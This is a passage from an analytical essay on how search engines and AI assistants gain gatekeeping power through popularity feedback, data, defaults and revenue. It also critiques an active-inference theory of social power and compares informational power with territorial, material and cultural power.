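| 1 | 0.60 | The shares settle at a split that depends on chance |
| 2 | 0.69 | One source gets nearly all newcomers |

At g = 2, newcomers favour the leader by more than existing users do, so its share rises and it becomes even more attractive. A leader with 70% of users gets 84% of newcomers, and one with 80% gets 94%. Any g above 1 eventually produces a winner that takes all, though at 1.1 this could take an extremely long time. At g = 0.5, a leader with 60% of users gets only 55% of newcomers, so its share falls.

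When g is exactly 1, newcomers match the existing split on average, so the shares don't tend to move in either direction, and where they end up depends on early luck. If the two sources start with 6 users and 4, the first could easily end up with anywhere from 30% to 86% of users. If they start with 60 and 40, it will probably end up with between 50% and 70%.

Oliveira and Spencer also show that, for any g above 0.5, the probability that the smaller source will eventually take a permanent lead falls exponentially with the number of users the two already have. If it were 10% with 100 users, it would be roughly 1% with 200 users and the same split. The model assumes that users never leave a source and that neither source is better. Real users can switch, so real comebacks should be easier.

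Measured values of the exponent g lie on both sides of 1. Kunegis, Blattner and Moser (2013), in *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks*, took the first 75% of the links in each of 47 online networks and checked how well an item's links at that point predicted how many more it would get. They found that g was below 1 in 70% of the networks, including those for friendships and product ratings, and above 1 in the rest, including editing on Wikipedia and listening on the music site Last.fm. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) cites values of about 1.25 for scientific citations and 0.8 to 0.9 for collaborations among scientists or film actors. In some networks, the effect reverses for the items with the most links.

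These figures suggest that popularity alone does not usually produce a single winner. Neither paper measured search engines or assistants, so the figures are weak evidence about them. The figures also cannot be used to separate the effect of popularity from that of quality, since a good song attracts listeners both early and late because it is good.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports a cleaner test, in which 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others, split among eight separate "worlds", also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who saw no counts, and a song's success varied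 more between worlds than chance would explain. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

A second version of the experiment listed the songs in order of downloads instead of in a random grid, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. This version gave popular songs a better place on the page as well as a visible count. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) cites a study by Hogg and Lerman, in which position had twice the effect of social influence, and a laboratory experiment that found no effect of social influence. Much of the cycle may therefore depend on how the company orders the list.

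That company can also start the cycle with false information. *Leading the Herd Astray* inverted the download counts in a similar market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not sustain itself across the market as a whole.

A platform can weaken the cycle by showing some items regardless of their popularity. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (2025), a paper on the earnings of people who publish through the membership site Patreon, models a platform that directs a fraction γ of attention at random and the rest according to existing popularity. The more it directs at random, the more evenly attention spreads. Adding this to the rule above, with two sources and g = 2, makes the leader's share level off at

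s = ½ (1 + √(1 − 2γ))

If a fifth of newcomers choose at random, the leader ends up with about 89% of users instead of nearly all of them, and if half do, its advantage disappears. But more random choice also means that people see more things they don't want.

Attention can become very unequal even when popularity does not feed on itself. In *Meritocracy versus Matthew-effect*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) found that follower counts were more unequal on the Chinese video site Bilibili, where people mostly follow strangers for their content, than in Facebook networks at four American universities. They reproduce the difference with a model in which people follow a new account only if it is better than every account they already follow. Popularity plays no part in that model, yet a few accounts get most of the followers. The difference may have other causes, since Bilibili may also promote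 popular videos and people can have only so many friends at university. But if quality is the cause, a newcomer can end the leader's dominance by being better. This is less likely when quality matters little. *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks* (2026) reports simulations in which strong feedback sometimes made a worse channel highly popular because it had an early advantage.

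### Use yields data that improves the service

More searches give a search engine more clicks to learn from, which should improve its results and bring in more searches. This cycle is strong only if extra data noticeably improves the results and better results win users. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) found that both effects are weak.

They estimated the first from Bing's records of 43,991 search terms that it had not seen in the previous year, tracking how often people clicked the top result as searches for each term accumulated. Clicks tended to decline over a term's life for other reasons, perhaps because later users already knew the news they were looking up. The researchers therefore used only the changes that came from Bing putting a different page on top. Going from 1 search to 5,000 raised the click-through rate by about 6.1 percentage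 points, or roughly half a point for each doubling.

Returns to data diminish sharply, because a search engine must double its data to gain each further half point in click-through rate. Access to Google's data would raise Bing's rate only from 23.5% to 24.8%. With returns like these, a leader that always has ten times as much data as its rival keeps a lead of one or two points, however large both become.

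The second effect comes from an experiment in which researchers paid Google users to try Bing. For half of those who got the main offer, a browser extension reversed the order of the unpaid results on every page, so that the worst came first. These people rated Bing lower than the other half did and clicked on the top result much less. But when the payments stopped, Bing's share of their searches was only 3.4 percentage points lower than in the other half. That difference could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a loss of up to 9 points.

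In the researchers' model, feedback from data adds only about 1% to the effect of any other change in market share, equivalent to an r of about 0.01. They call this the more speculative part of their work. The estimate is based only on new search terms and leaves out other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more users. It also describes Bing, which already has a lot of data. About 39% of Bing's searches are for terms that people enter fewer than 100 times a year, and a much smaller search engine might have very little data on many of these.

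A second experiment shows how a company can do without a leader's data. Lei, Chen and Sen (2024), in *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, worked with a Chinese technology company whose app completes users' search queries as they type. The company had combined its own suggestions with those of the leading search engine. For 108 days, it withheld the leader's suggestions from a random group among 2.3 million users. These users clicked suggestions 4.6% less often than the rest. The gap was 8% to 9% in the first three weeks but only about 4% by the end.

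Lei and colleagues attribute the recovery to the company's own growing data, since the loss was smaller for queries that had accumulated more searches, though they call this evidence suggestive. If they are right, borrowing a leader's data helps a challenger at first but may slow the growth of the challenger's own data. But the company's search suggestions had about 100 million monthly users, and a start-up would take much longer to collect as much data.

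### Defaults keep people from trying rivals

Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android phones. The defaults bring in users and therefore advertising revenue, which pays for more defaults. Allcott and colleagues designed their experiment to find out why so few people switch to a competitor, even though Google has long argued that switching takes only a click.

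In March and April 2024, researchers recruited 2,354 people in the United States who used a desktop or laptop and installed the study's browser extension. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met all the conditions and kept the extension for two months. Before the experiment, 96% of them used Google for most of their searches. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to a control group or one of three treatments.

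| Treatment | What the researchers did | What Google users did |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked people to choose a default search engine and helped them set it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Paid trial | Paid people to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | At $10, 58% switched; 33% of those who switched kept Bing |
| Default change | Paid people $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted; after two months, 46% of these were still using Bing |

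The first result suggests that the effort of changing a setting hardly matters. When people had to choose a search engine, nearly all of them chose Google. The researchers estimate that the effort costs users less than a cent, so Google is right that switching is easy. In the European Union, screens that make people choose a search engine have reduced Google's market share by less than 2 percentage points, according to the researchers' summary in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication.

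The paid trial shows that many of these choices were based on a low opinion of Bing that using it could change. The 1.2% and the 33% are not directly comparable, because people who accept money to try Bing probably dislike it less to begin with. Comparing the whole groups avoids this problem. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22% of searches in the paid-trial group, including people who had turned down the money, and 2.5% in the active-choice group. Both groups had chosen freely, and the only difference was that one had used Bing first. Of those who stayed with Bing and answered a final survey, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

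The default change had the most lasting effect, although it involved only two days of payment. Bing's share among those who accepted fell to 66% after a week and 60% after two weeks, and then more slowly. For the whole group, including those who refused, it settled at 40%, well above the 22% in the paid-trial group, although that group had used Bing for longer. This is probably because nobody reminded the default-change group to choose again. Of those still using Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred it.

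From these patterns, the researchers estimate that 34% of users (plausible range 20% to 41%) are persistently inattentive, meaning they never reconsider their search engine. Inattention can keep people on any default, including a rival's. Among the few participants who already used Bing, 14% switched to Google when they had to choose.

The experiment therefore supports this cycle, but suggests its effect is limited. In the model, removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs raises Bing's share of US desktop searches from 11% to 24%, which still leaves Google with three quarters. Most people prefer Google, some of them strongly. But a payment of just $1 for two weeks was enough to give Bing 31% of searches in the group offered it, so many others hardly mind which they use.

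Experience with a rival search engine weakens the cycle, but being offered a choice does not by itself provide that experience. The results come from a fairly small number of paid survey-takers, who may be unusually willing to change search engines for $10. The experiment also left out phones, where changing the default may be harder. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had been a paid consultant for Google in litigation. Microsoft supplied the Bing data but had no right to review the paper.

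### Revenue buys computing capacity and talent

A company with more revenue can buy more chips and pay researchers more, and the resulting models may bring in more revenue. The largest American owners of AI computing hold a growing share of the world's total, which is consistent with this cycle. But it does not prove that revenue from AI caused the increase, since these companies could also draw on profits from advertising, shopping and software.

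Chips lose their value as a source of power unless their owner keeps buying more. If world capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, a company that owns 25% of it and stops buying will own about 7.6% after one year and 2.3% after two. A chip owner is therefore less secure than a landowner, whose fields do not shrink when a neighbour buys more. The need to keep buying also favours companies that can afford to spend every year.

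Outside money can break the cycle at its first step. OpenAI and Anthropic paid for computing with investors' money long before their revenue could cover it. But because they rent their chips, their growth strengthens a different cycle, in which cloud companies such as Amazon can use the rent to build more data centres. So a new laboratory can take customers from an older one and still add to the power of the companies that own the chips.

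Companies find it harder to keep researchers than chips, because researchers can resign and take much of what they know with them, as the founders of Anthropic did when they left OpenAI. High pay may attract good researchers to the leading company, but it also makes them attractive to investors who want to fund a rival. How far these effects cancel out is uncertain. A company can also use its money to influence the rules it has to follow, in which case government becomes part of the cycle.

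### Entrants against leaders

Leaders in these markets have lost their positions before. Google displaced older search engines such as AltaVista, and Facebook overtook MySpace, although the older services began with more users and more data. More recently, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it was not the default on any phone or browser, and OpenAI had no search records to learn from. People tried it because it did something new, so Google's defaults did not keep them from finding out how good it was.

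ChatGPT then became the leader, and its own lead may already be weakening. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported in June that consumers were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026, in Russian) cites estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower that give ChatGPT 46.4% of the market, Gemini 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3%. It also puts their monthly users at 1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million. The market shares are proportional to these user numbers, so they seem to be shares of users, and someone who uses two assistants is probably counted twice.

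ChatGPT's share looks very different when measured by use. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that in September 2026, ChatGPT received more than 81% of all visits to the websites and apps of six chatbots, or 61 billion out of 76 billion. Both estimates could be right if many people have tried a second assistant but still use ChatGPT most of the time. Visits reflect attention better than user numbers do, so ChatGPT's hold on attention may be much stronger than the June headlines suggested. However, this count could miss people who use Gemini inside other Google products.

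Gemini's growth is also weak evidence that newcomers can succeed. According to Monavista Daily, people usually choose it because it works well with Google's other services. A company can therefore use its position in one market to challenge the leader in another. Claude is a better example of a newcomer, since Anthropic had no search engine, browser or phone operating system to promote it with.

### From search to AI assistants

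In search, the evidence is strongest for the default cycle, because a randomised experiment shows that some people stay with a default they would leave if they had tried the alternative. The data cycle appears to have a real but small effect, at least between search engines as large as Google and Bing. Popularity clearly reinforces itself in music markets, and it could do the same in search through ranking by past clicks, but nobody has shown that g exceeds 1 in search. The revenue cycle is plausible, and Google's payments for defaults are a visible part of it, but its strength is unknown.

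Defaults will probably matter for assistants too, since an assistant built into a phone or office program reaches people without their choosing it, as AI Overviews do. If a third of users never reconsider their search engine, many may never reconsider their assistant. But assistants are new and change quickly, which gives people more reasons to try another. People's opinions of rival assistants may therefore be more accurate than Google users' opinions of Bing, or at least go out of date sooner.

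The data cycle is weak in search, but that is a poor guide to assistants. Bing's records show how much a search engine learns from clicks on a list, whereas a conversation reveals what the user wanted, what they rejected and often whether the answer worked, so data from use could be more valuable for assistants. An assistant's memory of its user adds to its developer's advantage, because a rival cannot replace that memory with data from other people. But developers can train a capable assistant largely on text that did not come from its users, which is how ChatGPT could start without any users.

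Popularity may influence people's choice of assistant less than their choice of songs to download, because conversations are private and no public count appears beside each answer. It could have more influence on which sources assistants use. If an assistant tends to cite sites that many others link to, and people then link to the sites it cites, those sites gain both citations and links.

The revenue cycle is the one most likely to be stronger for assistants than it was for search. A laboratory that cannot pay for its next training run will soon be selling an outdated model, whereas a search engine that falls behind can still serve good results from last year's index. Open-weight models limit this effect, because a company can build an assistant on one for far less than it would cost to train its own model.

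## A mathematical theory of attention as social power

Popularity, data, defaults and revenue can each strengthen a gatekeeper, but researchers have mostly studied them separately. Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, try to explain social power with a single mathematical theory. In their view, it comes from attracting the attention of people who can help carry out one's plans, and from processing information well. Each ability strengthens the other. People follow someone who seems to know what will happen, because doing so makes their own lives less uncertain. The followers then take over tasks and supply information, so the leader can plan further ahead and attract more followers.

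The four researchers released the paper in January 2025, and three of them published a revised version in the journal *Entropy* in May. VERSES, an AI company that employed Albarracin, funded the work. Both versions start from Weber's definition of power as the probability that someone gets their way despite resistance. They combine several existing measures that each cover part of this probability, but neither has an equation for the probability itself.

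### Active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and behaviour that grew out of neuroscience. It treats a living thing as if it had a model of how the world produces what it senses. When its sensations don't match the model's predictions, the living thing can change its beliefs or change the world. Someone who expects a warm room and feels cold can conclude that the heating is off, or can turn it on.

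According to the theory, both responses reduce a quantity called free energy:

F = D[ q(s) ‖ p(s|o) ] − ln p(o)

Here o is what the agent observes and s is the hidden cause. The agent's current belief about the cause is q(s), while p(s|o) is the belief that its model and the observation would justify. The last term, −ln p(o), is surprise, which is larger the less likely the observation was. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

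D[ q ‖ p ] = Σ q ln(q/p)

Suppose a diner enters a restaurant and nobody greets her. She thought this had a 20% chance of happening, so her surprise is −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) She should now think it 80% likely that guests seat themselves here, but she still puts it at 50%. Her belief is 0.22 nats from the correct one, and her free energy is the sum of the two, 1.83 nats. Changing her estimate to 80% removes the 0.22. To avoid more surprises, she has to act, for example by asking a waiter what to do.

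An agent chooses between plans by estimating the expected free energy, G, of each one, where a lower G is better. A plan has a lower G if it is likely to produce outcomes the agent prefers or to teach the agent something about the world. The agent may therefore try an unfamiliar restaurant to find out what it is like, even though the visit is less predictable.

### Scripts

Other people are a major source of uncertainty, and scripts reduce it. A script is a shared expectation about how to behave in a certain kind of situation. *A Variational Approach to Scripts* (Albarracin, Constant et al., 2021) distinguishes strong scripts, which have a fixed order, from weak ones, which don't. A North American restaurant has a strong script, in which a host seats the guests, who then order, eat and pay. The script for a library is mostly weak, since visitors are expected to be quiet throughout and not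 at a particular step.

People also need cues to tell them which script applies. The journal version of the power theory gives the probability that someone chooses plan π after seeing cue o as

P(π|o) ∝ exp(−G(π)) · P(o|π)

where P(o|π) is how well the cue fits the idea that π is the expected thing to do. Suppose a hungry guest would rather sit down at once (G = 1) than wait for a host (G = 2). Without a cue, the formula gives a 27% chance of waiting. If a sign asks guests to wait, the cue fits waiting much better than sitting down, say 0.9 against 0.1, and the chance of waiting rises to 77%. The owner has changed what the guest will probably do without giving a direct order or making the wait any more pleasant. This is the closest the theory comes to Weber's probability.

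Scripts can help those already in power by making existing roles seem natural. In the journal version of *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that scripts also help people communicate and avoid conflict. They also treat political narratives as scripts, and suggest that people under economic or physical strain are more likely to rely on simple narratives that promise certainty. This is plausible, but they do not test it.

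### Empowerment

The theory measures a person's control over their surroundings by their empowerment, a concept from research on artificial agents. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, because having more options prepares them for more situations. The formula is

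E = max I(A; S′)

where A is the agent's action or series of actions and S′ is the state of the world afterwards. I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one of these reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. In terms of entropy, H, which measures uncertainty,

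I(A; S′) = H(A) + H(S′) − H(A, S′)

Suppose an assistant lists four hotels and a traveller can book any of them. If all four choices are equally likely, the choice and the result each have an entropy of 2 bits. Their joint entropy is also 2 bits, because each choice has exactly one result. Empowerment is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. If the assistant hides two hotels and the traveller knows of no others, only two results are possible and empowerment falls to 1 bit, although all four hotels still have rooms. If the assistant listed all four but ignored the traveller's choice and booked one at random, the joint entropy would be 4 bits and empowerment would be zero.

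Salge and colleagues also require that agents can perceive the results of their actions. By their measure, a traveller who could book any of the four hotels but could never find out which one they had booked would have no empowerment.

In Lazar's terms, empowerment is "power to" do something. Albarracin and colleagues extend it to "power over" others by counting other people's plans and beliefs as part of the world that an agent can affect. The Powermeter experiment allows a rough calculation of this power. Suppose a search engine either leaves the top result in place or moves it down one place, and the outcome is whether the user clicks on it. The measured click rates, 43% in the top place and 24% one place down, give an empowerment of only about 0.03 bits per search. Counting which other page the user clicked could raise the figure somewhat.

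The page loses 19 clicks per hundred searches from the same swap, which is a lot for its owner. The two figures differ so much because empowerment measures how reliably the engine can determine what one person does, while performative power measures how far it can shift what people do on average. Low empowerment is therefore not evidence that a gatekeeper's total effect is small.

Higher empowerment does not always indicate a greater potential to achieve desired states, contrary to what Albarracin and colleagues write. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an agent can have high empowerment that is useless for every goal a person might hold. For example, a booking app with 1,024 background colours and no hotels would give the traveller 10 bits of empowerment, five times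 as much as the app with four hotels. Empowerment also stays the same if the app secretly scrambles the bookings so that each choice leads to the wrong hotel. In simulations of random environments, empowerment was correlated with the ability to reach one's goals, but the situation with the highest empowerment was also the best for reaching goals only about half the time.

### When one side's beliefs move much less

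The theory's sign of unequal power concerns two people who influence each other until they agree. If i ends up close to where they started and j does not, i may be the more powerful. In symbols, after a long time,

D[ qᵢ(end) ‖ qᵢ(start) ] ≪ D[ qⱼ(end) ‖ qⱼ(start) ]

Suppose a leader thinks a project has a 0.9 chance of success, a follower gives it 0.1, and they settle on 0.8. The leader's change is

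0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.04 nats

and the follower's is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.36 nats

The follower's probability moved seven times as far as the leader's, but the follower's divergence is about 30 times as large because the measure gives extra weight to overturning a confident belief.

The same numbers can arise without any power. Suppose two commuters estimate the chance that a certain train will be on time. It was on time for 63 of the first commuter's 70 trips and for one of the second's 10. If they pool their records, the train was on time for 64 of 80 trips, so both now estimate 0.8. Their beliefs have moved exactly as in the first example, but only because one of them had more evidence. Albarracin and colleagues allow for such cases, since they write only that the smaller change "may" result from greater power, but they do not suggest how to distinguish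 them from cases of power.

One way is to ask whether the person whose view barely changed could have led the other to a different conclusion. The commuter with 70 trips could not have done so honestly. An experiment could test this by randomly choosing one member of a group to receive better evidence and another to have a more prominent position. If the group came to agree with the prominent member even when someone else had better evidence, attention itself would be influencing the group.

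The sign can also miss real power. An employee may follow an instruction while still believing it is foolish, so that nobody's beliefs have changed. If two people read the same article at the top of a feed and come to agree, comparing their beliefs may make one look like the leader, although the platform influenced both. The feed's ranking system can have this influence without having any opinion on the article's subject. The comparison also uses beliefs after a long time, so it leaves out temporary persuasion, even when it is strong enough to decide an election.

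The sign also cannot distinguish persuasion from coercion, because the formula measures only how far each person moved, not why. In the journal version, Albarracin and colleagues call power "inevitably coercive", but also describe confident leaders who bring others into agreement without coercion.

### The missing test and the faulty equation

Neither version of the paper reports a simulation or any data. In the journal version, Albarracin and colleagues write that leaders have been found "empirically" to bring followers' beliefs into line with their own, but the study they cite is a simulation. *Interactive inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) puts two agents in a maze where they succeed only if both press the same button, red or blue. In one version of the task, only the leader knows the right colour. At first, the leader usually takes a longer route that reveals its goal early.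 As the follower becomes more certain, the leader switches to the shortest route.

Experiments with people have found similar signalling, so the model has some empirical support as an account of cooperation. The model is weak evidence about power, because Maisto and colleagues programmed the leader with the answer, so its beliefs hardly change. In addition, the follower's goal is to learn that answer, so the leader has no resistance to overcome. Maisto and colleagues leave competitive tasks to future research.

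Their other simulation, which has no fixed leader, only partly supports the idea that confidence attracts followers. Agents with weak beliefs often followed their partner. But when the researchers suddenly changed one agent's mind, so that the two held strong and conflicting beliefs, each acted on its own belief at first and the pair failed. Whether an agent follows may therefore depend more on its own uncertainty than on the leader's confidence.

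The January version also contains an equation that contradicts the text around it. It gives the plan an agent chooses as

π* = argmin [ G(π) + α · precision(Q(s|o, π)) ]

Argmin means the agent picks the plan with the lowest total. Q(s|o, π) stands for the beliefs the plan would lead to, and precision is how confident the agent would be in them. According to the text, α reflects a power to make certain beliefs seem more reliable and so amplify their effect. But if α is positive, greater confidence raises the total and makes the agent less likely to choose the plan.

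For example, suppose plan A has a G of 2 and leads to beliefs with a precision of 4, while plan B has a G of 2.5 and a precision of 1. If α is 0.5, the totals are 4 for A and 3 for B. The agent picks B because its total is lower, even though A has the better G and leads to more confident beliefs. If the plus sign were a minus sign, the totals would be 0 and 2, and the agent would pick A.

The plus sign may be a misprint, and the journal version leaves the equation out. The standard approach, which Maisto and colleagues use, is to multiply G by the precision γ. Apart from habit, the probability of a plan is then proportional to exp(−γG). If two plans have a G of 1 and 2, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time when γ is 1 and 95% when γ is 3. More confidence, meaning a higher γ, therefore makes the agent more likely to pick the better plan without changing which plan is better. Albarracin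 and colleagues did not replace their equation with one like this, so their published theory has no formula for how a powerful person changes someone else's confidence, although they treat this as one of the main ways power works.

Simulating the theory should be possible. *Social Reality Construction via Active Inference* (2026) describes a simulation of many agents on a social network who exchange messages, create new things and selectively adopt what others create. Groups with similar beliefs formed along the network's clusters. To test the theory, researchers could give some of these agents more attention or better information at the start and see whether their advantage grows.

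### Disputes over the free energy principle

Active inference is based on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) calls "influential and controversial". The principle applies to any self-organising system that has a statistical boundary with its surroundings and keeps itself in a steady state, much as a body uses energy from food to keep its temperature constant. According to the principle, any such system can be interpreted as minimising free energy, and so as drawing inferences about the world outside it. A company or a society may not meet these conditions, especially when its technology and membership change quickly.

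The main criticism of the principle is that it is too general. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) points out that different applications use different models and approximations, so it is hard to know what the principle itself predicts. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) still describes generality as the core of the criticism. This is a serious problem for a theory of power, because the theory can explain both why someone keeps following a commentator (to reduce uncertainty) and why the same person leaves for a rival (to gather information). Researchers can rule out either outcome only by specifying the person's beliefs and preferences in advance.

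Defenders of the free energy principle accept that nobody can falsify it. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to simulate the path of a particular ball but not to learn how to throw one. Specific applications may still be testable. This defence of the principle is reasonable, but it does not support any particular application. Albarracin and colleagues have yet to provide the equivalent of the ball's starting position and speed for the users of a feed or an assistant.

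Other critics argue that people who use the principle confuse a mathematical model with the thing it describes. A free energy model may fit someone's behaviour even if their brain is doing something quite different. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that the principle is a consistent way to model things that themselves model their surroundings, and that using it properly does not involve this mistake. Albarracin and colleagues accept the warning for their own work, writing that "the math is never the territory".

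The mathematics is also disputed. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, challenged some of it after Friston had commented on an earlier version of their paper. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues later identified an ambiguity in equations that describe how a system changes. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted the results as accurate but argued that Aguilera and colleagues had misinterpreted how free energy relates to surprise, and that the results did not undermine the principle.

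These technical disputes matter less for the theory of power than the problem of generality does. Empowerment and the divergence between beliefs come from information theory, and researchers could still use both even if the free energy principle were wrong.

### What the theory adds

The theory is most useful for explaining why people willingly give gatekeepers their attention. A ranked page or a confident answer saves people the work of finding out for themselves. This suggests that gatekeepers have the most influence where people are most uncertain. Powermeter's larger effects for queries with many candidate results fit this prediction, but they may only reflect how close the leading pages are in quality.

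The theory also connects mechanisms that are easy to study separately. It links the power to direct attention with the power to predict, and uses preferential attachment to explain how a leader's following grows. But it doesn't estimate how strong these links are, so it can't show whether a leader's advantage would level off or keep growing. In the research on Bing, both halves of a similar cycle were weak.

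The equations also leave out money. A platform turns attention into computing capacity mainly by selling advertisements and buying chips, rather than by having followers take over tasks.

The equations also leave out competition, which is central to the model by Hardt and colleagues. An assistant that removes a lot of uncertainty has little power over its users if another would remove just as much. Because the theory has no term for the alternative, it cannot distinguish a popular guide whom followers could easily replace from one they cannot do without.

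## Comparison with territorial, material and cultural power

Earlier writers explained power by territory, material resources and culture, but Albarracin and colleagues write that power "can now be understood in terms of informational and computational power". This claim cannot be tested with their equations, because nothing in them represents land, money or armies. Asking the same questions about each form of power is a better test.

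Territorial power is control over land and the people who live there, usually backed by an army or police force. Material power comes from owning money, goods and the means of producing them. Cultural power comes from shaping what people value, respect or take for granted.

Territorial, material and cultural power are close to the categories used by the historical sociologist Michael Mann. In *The Sources of Social Power*, he traces power to ideological, economic, military and political sources. *Michael Mann on power* (2013) quotes his definitions of military power as the organisation of "concentrated and lethal violence" and of political power as the central regulation of a territory, so territorial power combines the two. Economic power is material. Ideological power, which Mann traces to people's need for meaning and shared norms, is mostly cultural. He does not list information as a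 separate source.

| Question | Territorial | Material | Cultural | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the holder have? | Land, borders, armed forces | Money, goods, factories | Prestige, education, influence over norms | Attention, private knowledge, forecasts, computing capacity |
| Can two parties hold it at once? | Rarely | No, though they can divide it into shares | Yes, many people can share a norm or a skill | Facts, yes; a minute of attention or a chip, no |
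| How does it grow? | Conquest, settlement, purchase | Profit and reinvestment | Upbringing, schooling, ritual | Use, defaults, experiments, buying chips |
| How does the holder lose it? | Invasion, revolt, secession | Bankruptcy, taxes, confiscation | Slowly, or in a crisis that discredits old beliefs | Users leave, secrets leak, rivals catch up, chips age |
| How visible is it? | Very | Partly | Hardly, while people take it for granted | Hardly, since people rarely see what a system left out |
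| How do people resist it? | Fighting, fleeing, disobeying | Strikes, boycotts, buying elsewhere | Dissent, rival movements | Switching, browser extensions, leaks, regulation |
| How readily does it convert? | Into wealth, through taxes | Into most other forms, often quickly | Slowly, into jobs, loyalty and connections | Quickly into money, less surely into votes, and into force only with a state's help |

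### Sharing information and dividing attention

People can share information without losing it, but they cannot give away land or money and still have it. Attention is limited in a similar way. A newspaper can send one article to a million readers and still have it, but a reader who spends ten minutes on the article cannot give the same ten minutes to another newspaper.

People who share a fact still know it, but they can lose the power it gave them. A trader who alone knows that a copper mine is about to close can buy copper before the price rises. If she tells everyone first, she loses that advantage. People whose power depends on private knowledge therefore guard it, while those who want attention often give information away.

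Attention also resembles land in that its total supply hardly grows. A billion people who are awake for 16 hours a day have 16 billion waking hours between them. World computing capacity has more than tripled each year, but a company can gain an extra hour of someone's day only by taking it from something else. Unlike land, users can leave one company for another.

Cultural power depends on the same hours of people's time as control of attention. In *Forms of Capital*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu uses "cultural capital" to mean knowledge, manners, cultural goods and qualifications that bring people advantages. He compares learning to building muscle or getting a suntan, because it takes a person's own time and nobody else can do it for them. What people learn can last for life, whereas in experiments, a persuasive conversation with an AI lost most of its effect within months. An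 hour at school may therefore have a more lasting influence than an hour on a feed, although these experiments did not compare the two.

A trained AI model does not fit Bourdieu's account of cultural capital well. He points out that people cannot hand over personal knowledge instantly, as they can money, and that it dies with them. But a model's file contains something like a translator's or programmer's skill, and the owner can copy or sell the file, or a thief can steal it.

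### Power without commands

Informational power can be as hard to notice as a market's power and as centralised as a state's. Mann distinguishes authoritative power, in which people knowingly obey commands, from diffused power, which constrains them without anyone giving an order. Armies and states mostly use authoritative power, while markets and ideologies mostly use diffused power. People may come to see a market's constraints as natural, and a ranking can seem just as natural to its users. But the platform X can change how much a like counts in its ranking for all users at once, whereas nobody can reset every price in a competitive market.

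Lazar uses the word "power" more narrowly, only for relations between agents. He accepts that social structures, such as norms and networks of roles, affect people's lives and help to determine who has power over whom. This definition suits gatekeepers, since there is usually a company or government whose decisions others can challenge, and a regulator can fine a company for how it ranks content. It suits culture less well, because a regulator has no comparable way to penalize a norm. Patriarchy, Mann's example of an ideology hidden inside institutions, has lasted a long time even under attack.

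Mann also distinguishes extensive power, which organises many people over a large area, from intensive power, which wins strong commitment from the people it organises. Feeds have extensive power, but the experiments give little sign that they have much intensive power. X's algorithm shifted some opinions on current issues without changing party loyalty. Mann thinks the greatest power combines both kinds, so a gatekeeper that wanted its users to make sacrifices would probably need help from a movement or state that already had their loyalty.

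People can also escape power by leaving. In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff summarises evidence that early human groups restrained would-be rulers with gossip, scorn and shunning, or moved away from them. Farming on fertile river plains helped keep people in one place, and lasting hierarchies followed. An AI assistant's memory of its users also makes it harder for them to leave, though to a much smaller degree.

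### Older monopolies of knowledge

Informational power is much older than computers. In *The Bias of Communication*, the Canadian economic historian Harold Innis (1949) describes "monopolies of knowledge", in which a small group controls much of what a society can record and learn. *Communications, Time and Power* (2009) explains that Innis wanted to study these monopolies alongside the struggle for supremacy between states, churches and commerce.

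Ancient Egypt is one of Innis's main examples. Farming there depended on forecasting the Nile's floods, and he argues that a reliable calendar helped establish an absolute monarchy. The kings recorded their authority in stone, which lasts but is hard to move. Papyrus was lighter and more efficient, and its use helped create a profession of scribes. Royal authority began to decline after about 2540 BC, probably around the time priests discovered a more accurate calendar. The priests gained power, which a difficult script helped protect.

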